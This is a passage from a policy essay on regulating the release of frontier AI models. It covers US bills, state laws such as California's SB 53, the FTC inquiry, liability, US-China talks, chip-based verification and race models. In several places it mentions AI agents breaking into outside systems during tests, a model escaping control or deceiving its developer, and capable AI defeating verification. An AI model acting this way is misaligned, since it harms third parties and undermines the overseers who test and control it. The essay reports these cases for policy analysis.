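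Slow procedure may be the hardest obstacle. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments before the rule takes effect, and Mark and Scher worry that this is too slow for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules, and the largest developers would have another year after the first licence to hire an assessor. The first assessments could therefore take place roughly 18 months after the law passed, and by then developers would probably have released several new generations of models.

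The bills also make it hard to extend coverage. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress to change which systems are covered. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but could not lower it. If engineers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, neither department could extend coverage to that model without Congress.

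### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Critics say licensing favours incumbents. A company with billions in revenue can pay for lawyers and evaluators and survive a 60-day wait, while a start-up may run out of money. The largest developers would also have the most influence over the standards, because they employ many of the people who understand the models.

Supporters can reply that the law would cover very few companies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. No small start-up would meet those conditions.

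But exemptions based on a company's size weaken the main argument for approval. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would escape the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments even if its model were as capable as the market leader's. If an approval law had the same exemption, the smaller company could launch while the leader waited, and the leader would be under as much pressure to race as before. A rule based on the model's capabilities would avoid this problem but bring back the burden on small developers.

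To reduce that burden, LawAI, a legal research institute, has proposed that a regulation take effect only once an automated system can determine cheaply and accurately whether a model is covered. In its example, each check would cost no more than $10,000 and every company could buy one on fair terms. This would help with compliance costs but do little about the burden of waiting. LawAI notes that automation might not make a mandatory delay of several months any less burdensome.

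Large companies would therefore keep some advantage. Supporters accept this because they think a dangerous release could do far more damage than weaker competition. They rely on the authority to refuse a leading company's model when the evidence warrants it, and to apply the same rule to every rival that could take that company's place.

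## The case for disclosure, audits and liability instead of approval

An approval requirement works only if officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one before the public uses it. The third group doubts that anyone can do this yet. A regulator who had to decide anyway would hold back some harmless models and clear some dangerous ones, and the public might trust the cleared models too much. This group would therefore leave the release decision with the company. The law would make developers publish how they manage serious risks, report accidents and submit to audits. A company could still release a dangerous model, but it would know that it had to pay for any harm it caused.

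California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. In their analysis, California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make the largest developers safe and accountable. The legislature found that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or complete enough to protect the public.

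### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, but counts only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators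 and how it reviews test results when deciding on a release. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify which results should stop a release.

A large developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish the report on launch day, which gives outsiders no time to object before the release.

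Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped a test and broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

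The public will not see the incident reports either. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027. The reports could help officials spot patterns, but they will do little to embarrass a particular company.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections could help reveal a suppressed test result. But the legislature removed contractors from them, so outside testers on contract may be more vulnerable to retaliation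 than staff.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further and would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped that prohibition and a requirement for annual audits, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

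The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's closely, often word for word. It gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, 72 hours from when they determine or reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Earlier amendments had removed the bill's whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

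The legislature also reduced the fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

### Illinois and independent audits

A company that writes its own framework and judges its own compliance may overlook its failures. California's expert group therefore recommended independent audits, but neither California nor New York included them in its final law. Illinois included them in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The act will legally require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, whereas the audit promised in the White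 House Accord is not a legal duty.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's whistleblower protections and disclosures to the state begin on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives auditors time to build expertise.

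| Law | Who is covered | What is due before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 training operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; report on the model by launch | State office reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
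| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Report on the model; published framework from 2028 | Independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An annual audit can also come too late to affect a release. If a company releases a model in February and the auditor arrives in November, the auditor can show that the company ignored its own rules, but the findings could influence only later releases.

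Auditors also need independence and a clear definition of what to measure. Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits. At a panel on 1 December 2026, state representative Doug Fiefia said lawmakers were looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that legislators first had to define what an audit would measure, as Keith reported.

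Two California bills addressed the supply of trustworthy auditors. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Under an early version of SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would have certified models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. This would have encouraged companies to seek outside review and meet the certifier's standards, but if those standards were weak, it would also have protected companies that should have been held liable.

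### How a promise becomes enforceable

None of the three state laws prohibits releasing a model just because it is dangerous, but under SB 53 a company can still face penalties for a release that breaks its own rules.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past the model's filters. The testers get past them, and the company launches anyway. It has broken the law by failing to follow its framework. If it claims in its launch report that it followed the framework, it has probably also made a false statement, which is a separate violation. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a claim based on an honest misreading of the tests might not be a violation.

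The framework could matter in private lawsuits too. The state laws don't let victims sue for a violation, but SB 53 leaves the developer's other legal duties in place. Someone harmed by the model could bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence that it knew what precautions it should have taken.

Voluntary commitments have therefore been more binding since SB 53 took effect in 2026. But a company can avoid much of the risk of breaking them by promising less. For example, a framework under which executives will "consider" test results is hard to violate. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

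The penalties are also small. SB 53's fine of up to $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the law's main duties. The statute doesn't say how many violations a single release involves, so a court might multiply the fine, but even ten violations would cost less than the 3 per cent of turnover that the EU can demand.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

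The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. If a company advertises safeguards it doesn't have, the FTC can investigate without an AI-specific law.

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside systems during tests.

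On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, which should let investigators compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November it had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

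The investigation has already created some financial risk. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. Investors can consider that risk before any court rules.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also seems unwilling to let companies blame their models. He said logs showed the agents following instructions rather than acting on their own. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that he suggested developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests then hack someone. But the incidents happened during testing, so the inquiry is so far only weak evidence of whether the FTC would punish a company for releasing a model too early.

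### Pricing a risky release

Liability could affect release decisions more than the state fines do, because damages grow with the harm. Suppose a company has found a fault in a model. Launching now would earn it $150 million more than spending two months on a repair, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the fault will cause $20 billion of damage in those two months. Launching early would therefore cause $200 million of damage on average, so a company that expected to pay for all the damage would wait.

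Now suppose the company has only $10 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. Launching early becomes profitable, and the victims bear the other $10 billion if the accident happens. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Trouble proving causation can have the same effect. If victims had only an even chance of showing that the model caused their losses, a company able to pay the full $20 billion would also expect to lose only $100 million.

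Lawsuits over less catastrophic harms already seek much more than the state penalties. Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 for at least $2 billion over alleged harm to children, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Among other things, the state alleges that OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers after reports that the product was unsafe for them. Eight other states had sued the company in October. No court has yet ruled on Oregon's claims, but if the states win, developers will have reason to fear ordinary consumer and negligence law.

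Insurance could make developers pay for the risk of an accident when they release a model, rather than after the accident happens. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to examine the model, charge more for a riskier launch and require better safeguards. If the law or a major customer required insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover a model could stop its release. SB 53 does not require insurance.

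Insurers also have little past experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. A widely used model could harm many customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on only a few making claims. Insurers would probably cap payouts or exclude the worst events. Above the cap, the company would have to pay, and victims would bear any loss it could not cover.

### Attempts to override the state laws

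The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states. A federal law could override (preempt) them. Technology companies want one national rule because differing state rules are expensive to follow. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state protections and put little in their place.

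The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

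Federal pressure can weaken state AI laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Trahan's rewrite would allow stricter state laws in these areas. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority, but it wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

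As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the three state laws. Neither Fiefia nor the privacy group's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Critics of this approach say that it acts too late, because audits and lawsuits cannot reverse the deaths from a pandemic or recall an open-weight model. Developers are also least able to pay damages for the largest accidents (the judgment-proof problem). Some advocates of liability want other tools as well. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for both liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

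Supporters reply that the threat of penalties and lawsuits influences executives' decisions before anyone is hurt. They also expect smaller failures to come before serious ones. If developers report these, legislators can tighten the rules and engineers can fix the causes. An approval authority would need the same evidence to know which models to refuse, and without it might approve a model that causes a disaster.

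This reply is strongest for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or growing numbers of minor cyberattacks. It is much weaker for a pathogen, where the first serious misuse could also be the worst. Narrow definitions of a reportable incident weaken it further, since a near miss that injures nobody may never reach the state office meant to learn from it.

The case for disclosure, audits and liability depends on the first serious accidents being small enough for companies to pay for, and happening early enough for others to learn from them before a larger one.

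## The case that one country cannot bind releases alone

Approval, audits and liability work only if a government can enforce them against the developer. If Congress made American companies wait for approval, a developer in China could still release models in most of the world. The fourth group starts from this limit but splits into two camps. One wants companies and states to agree on a common pace, while the other concludes that a country in the lead should not slow its own developers at all.

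### An agreed pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

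The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main worry was automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, while competition discourages any company from slowing down. The letter did not call for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so signing it committed the signatories to little. But it does show that senior people at rival companies share the concern, and any agreement would need their support.

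Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry then coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These promises give outsiders a better view of a company's work, but none would delay a release.

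Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing no matter what the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone slowed down. An approval law could make rivals in one country wait, but no authority could make both the United States and China wait, so the two governments would have to agree on terms and check that each was keeping them.

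Supporters of an agreement also point out that the worst harms would cross borders. A country that held back its own models would still be exposed to a pathogen made with help from a foreign model.

### Antitrust law

American companies that want to delay releases together face a legal problem even without foreign rivals. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model, but if three rivals agree not to launch before March, they are jointly limiting what customers can buy, and courts are very suspicious of such agreements. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

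A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Advocates of pacing AI make a similar argument when they say that competition makes companies release models too early.

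Companies can still ask the government to make everyone wait. Antitrust law generally protects such petitions, and "Pacing the Frontier" was one. Companies can also share test methods, which carries less legal risk than agreeing on launch dates. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this would not stop private lawsuits. Congress could remove the risk by exempting an agreement from antitrust law, or make the agreement unnecessary by ordering the delay itself. The coordination Amodei wants among companies therefore probably needs government help.

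### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) scheduled the next exchange for November but contained no commitment to test or delay a model.

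The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents domestically, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Congress has not passed a law requiring companies to make these reports.

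Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This could be a step toward limits on releases, since the two countries can't agree to hold back models above some level of danger unless they measure danger the same way.

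President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Earlier that day Trump had told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The governments did not include this in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

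As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place or that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The talks suggest that both governments see some shared danger, but they are not yet evidence that either would hold back a model because of it.

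### What an agreement would have to verify

Public releases are easy to see, so an agreement that only delayed them would need little inspection. But a country could keep most of the advantage by using an unreleased model in its armed forces or in research on the next model. A government that feared this would want to check rivals' training as well.

Large training runs need many specialised chips. Suppose an agreement covered runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. Thirty thousand such chips would take about three months to reach that threshold and would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling.

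Inspectors could easily examine a site of that size if they knew where it was, but it would be hard to identify by its power use because many ordinary data centres use as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors might count chips as they left the factory, register the owners, and check later that the chips were still at their declared locations. Chips that a country had bought or smuggled in before the agreement would be harder to find.

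Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let countries keep running existing services such as ChatGPT if inspectors could verify that the chips did no prohibited training. One proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results in a large training run, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions independently. Slow connections between the groups would therefore hamper training but leave the service usable. Inspectors could also get some clues about what was happening inside a building by monitoring its power use, heat and network traffic from outside.

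Developers could get round some of these checks. In much of today's training, a model learns from the results of attempting tasks, and these attempts look a lot like ordinary use. Engineers are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the threshold would have to fall over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that highly capable AI systems could defeat the verification.

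Governments can already observe public launches, find very large data centres in satellite images and demand records of licensed chip sales. They have no proven way to confirm what a rival's chips are computing without access to the site or the hardware. An agreement on release dates could begin fairly soon, but one on training would need inspections that neither the US nor China has publicly offered.

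### The case for keeping the lead

The other camp doubts that an agreement will come in time, if at all. They think an American delay would only give Americans less time to prepare for equally dangerous Chinese models. Bessent said on 20 November that attackers were using Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A more capable American model could find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploited them. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a limited release would do that without opening the model to everyone.

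Trump has made the same case in terms of national power. On 26 September, the day after the announcement with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and the Associated Press. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred term). If he is right that the winner takes everything, even a small risk of losing the lead could outweigh the benefits of a safer release.

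A country that limits releases alone could also lose customers to foreign developers. The first developer to launch may keep its customers for years, because they are reluctant to switch. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that countries unable to get American technology would turn to America's rivals, and limits on releases could have the same effect. According to Fortune, export controls cut off two Anthropic models for several weeks. A foreign bank that relied on one of them would have had good reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model, because no government could switch it off.

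Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes coordination for a different reason. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 15 September he suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company can hold back a dangerous model without making its rivals wait too.

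Bessent also sees the American lead as bargaining power. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, and he wanted to write American standards first and then "roll those out to the world". Supporters of an agreement could accept this reasoning, but China is unlikely to accept limits that leave the United States free to race ahead, so Washington would eventually have to offer some restraint of its own.

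### How much delay the lead allows

Both camps assume that a national rule makes a country lose ground to its rivals. How much it loses depends on the size of its lead and the length of the delay. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. A 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and a 60-day review up to two thirds. American companies may be only weeks apart, but an American rule would delay all of them equally.

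The loss also would not grow with each new model. If a review delayed the release of every American model by 30 days, customers would stay one month behind where they could have been, because engineers would keep working on the next model during the review. Developers would receive revenue and user feedback later, which might slow them a little. A halt to training would do much more harm, since every extra month would set the country back by another month.

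The administration's own conduct suggests that the United States can delay releases briefly without losing its lead. After the administration interrupted access to Anthropic's models and delayed the full launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Bessent still said that the United States was "obviously" ahead, and Trump said it led "by a lot". Both men have political reasons to say so, but they can't easily claim that the lead is secure and also that a delay of a few weeks would lose it. A six-month review, or a refusal to let a model launch at all, would be a much greater risk.

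### Reach over foreign companies

A national rule can also reach further than either camp assumes, because it can cover foreign developers. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Congress could likewise require Chinese developers to pass the same tests as American ones before selling access to their models in the United States. American companies would then not lose customers at home to foreign rivals that had skipped the tests.

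This works only if the foreign company needs the market. A developer that earns little in Europe can stay out, and Europeans would then go without the model while people elsewhere used it. People can also download an open-weight model from abroad even if its developer has no office or customers in their country.

Advanced chips give the United States a second source of influence. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access further, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Washington could offer to relax such limits in return for inspections or slower releases. But Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their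 own chips. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose this influence, and inspectors will find it harder to count China's chips without Beijing's consent.

An agreement on pace requires the United States and China to fear a dangerous model more than they fear coming second, and each to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. The argument against restraint holds only if even a short delay could make a leading country permanently lose its advantage, and if keeping that advantage would protect the country from the models its own companies release.

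## Whether competition defeats promises to wait

A company can promise in good faith to hold back a dangerous model, then change its mind when a rival is about to launch. Game theory helps explain when this is likely. There is also some evidence from 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models.

### A race between careful and careless teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

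A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ, the maximum capability, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that seldom changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions will always beat one that keeps them all.

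Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

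s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. This is the chance at the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose µ is 2 and the teams are completely hostile. Two teams would take full precautions, so there would be no disaster. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the five teams were half as hostile, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

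Information can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to about 42 per cent. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader only slightly ahead takes hardly any precautions.

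These effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because a strong and therefore careful team is more likely to win. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The result about information is a problem for people who want to publish test results. Companies learn from a published evaluation how close their rivals are, and a leader that finds its lead is small may hurry. But the main reason for testing is to stop dangerous releases, and nobody in the model can use the information to do that.

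### Adding time to the model

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also doesn't let teams wait while researchers learn more about safety. Teams can only choose how careful to be. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything.

A later model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), includes both waiting and a softer form of competition. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which reduces the danger of every later AI model. Arriving first makes a company more likely, but not certain, to win the commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

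A company in this model has two reasons to go too fast. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize, and it counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would also destroy its rivals' businesses. Together, these reasons mean that in the main scenario a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require under a rule that bound them all.

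The scenario has three companies and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The common rule that best serves their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the arrival of the more advanced AI by at most a year, the chance would be 47 per cent.

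These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the racing companies would match the example's pace. The best common rule would also cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, almost halting it. In this model, waiting helps only if safety research makes progress, and otherwise prolongs the exposure to danger.

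In the model, Gan finds that a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A small slowdown by one company could even make its rivals speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business. If every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent, because the companies would respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

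The model is about how fast companies develop AI, though, and delaying a release need not slow development much. So the model probably overstates what a company loses by launching a finished AI system a month late.

Some philosophers dispute that racing is in a developer's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing provokes the opponent to race and makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone, and it therefore disputes the standard view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If this is right, a company that understood its own interests would sometimes wait without any promise or penalty. But its executives would have to believe that the argument holds for both their company and its rivals.

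### When a penalty deters

The race models above have no regulator. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of the race, includes a chance that someone discovers a developer's unsafe work, after which nobody uses its products and it earns nothing. Discovery then works as a penalty, and any penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authority enforces the rule, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by launching instead of waiting.

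A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion, roughly what an unconfirmed press report attributed to OpenAI in September 2026, would take in about $5.75 billion in 30 days. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $2.1 billion. Even if the developer were certain to pay that fine, it would do better to launch if waiting cost it more than about 37 per cent of the month's revenue.

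| Penalty for launching 30 days early | Chance of enforcement | Expected cost | Share of 30 days' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of annual revenue (EU maximum) | Certain | $2.1 billion | 37 per cent |
| 3 per cent of annual revenue | One in four | $525 million | 9 per cent |
| $10 million a day (proposed FRONTIER Act maximum) | Certain | $300 million | 5 per cent |
| $1 million (state maximum for a first violation) | Certain | $1 million | 0.02 per cent |

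The company would earn enough to pay the $1 million penalty in under eight minutes.

The results for the 3 per cent fine depend on the length of the delay but not on the uncertain revenue figure, because the fine and the loss from waiting both grow in proportion to revenue. For a 60-day wait, a fine that was sure to be imposed would deter the company from releasing early only if it expected waiting to reduce its revenue over those 60 days by less than about 18 per cent.

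A company probably wouldn't lose 37 per cent of its revenue in the first month, because most customers would keep paying for its existing models. The greater danger is that some would move to a rival and stay there. If all customers spend the same, a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals what 3 per cent of them spend in a year. If a month's delay would drive away 4 per cent of customers for a year, the company would lose more revenue by waiting than it would pay in fines for launching. Serving fewer customers would also cut its costs, so it would lose less profit than revenue.

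Taking a model off the market can deter a company even when enforcement is much less likely. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion in Europe if the company waited and $1.25 billion if it launched early. If enforcement meant that the authority withdrew the model before it had earned anything, the company would do better to wait once the chance of enforcement passed 20 per cent. The model would probably earn something before the authority acted, so the required chance would be higher.

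Developers can be deterred by more than financial penalties. The FRONTIER Act would let courts imprison people who wilfully defied a suspension order, and a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its executives. Companies may also wait because they fear causing a disaster, which reduces G and makes a small penalty more effective. It is hard to know how much they fear this except from how they behave.

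### The promises companies weakened

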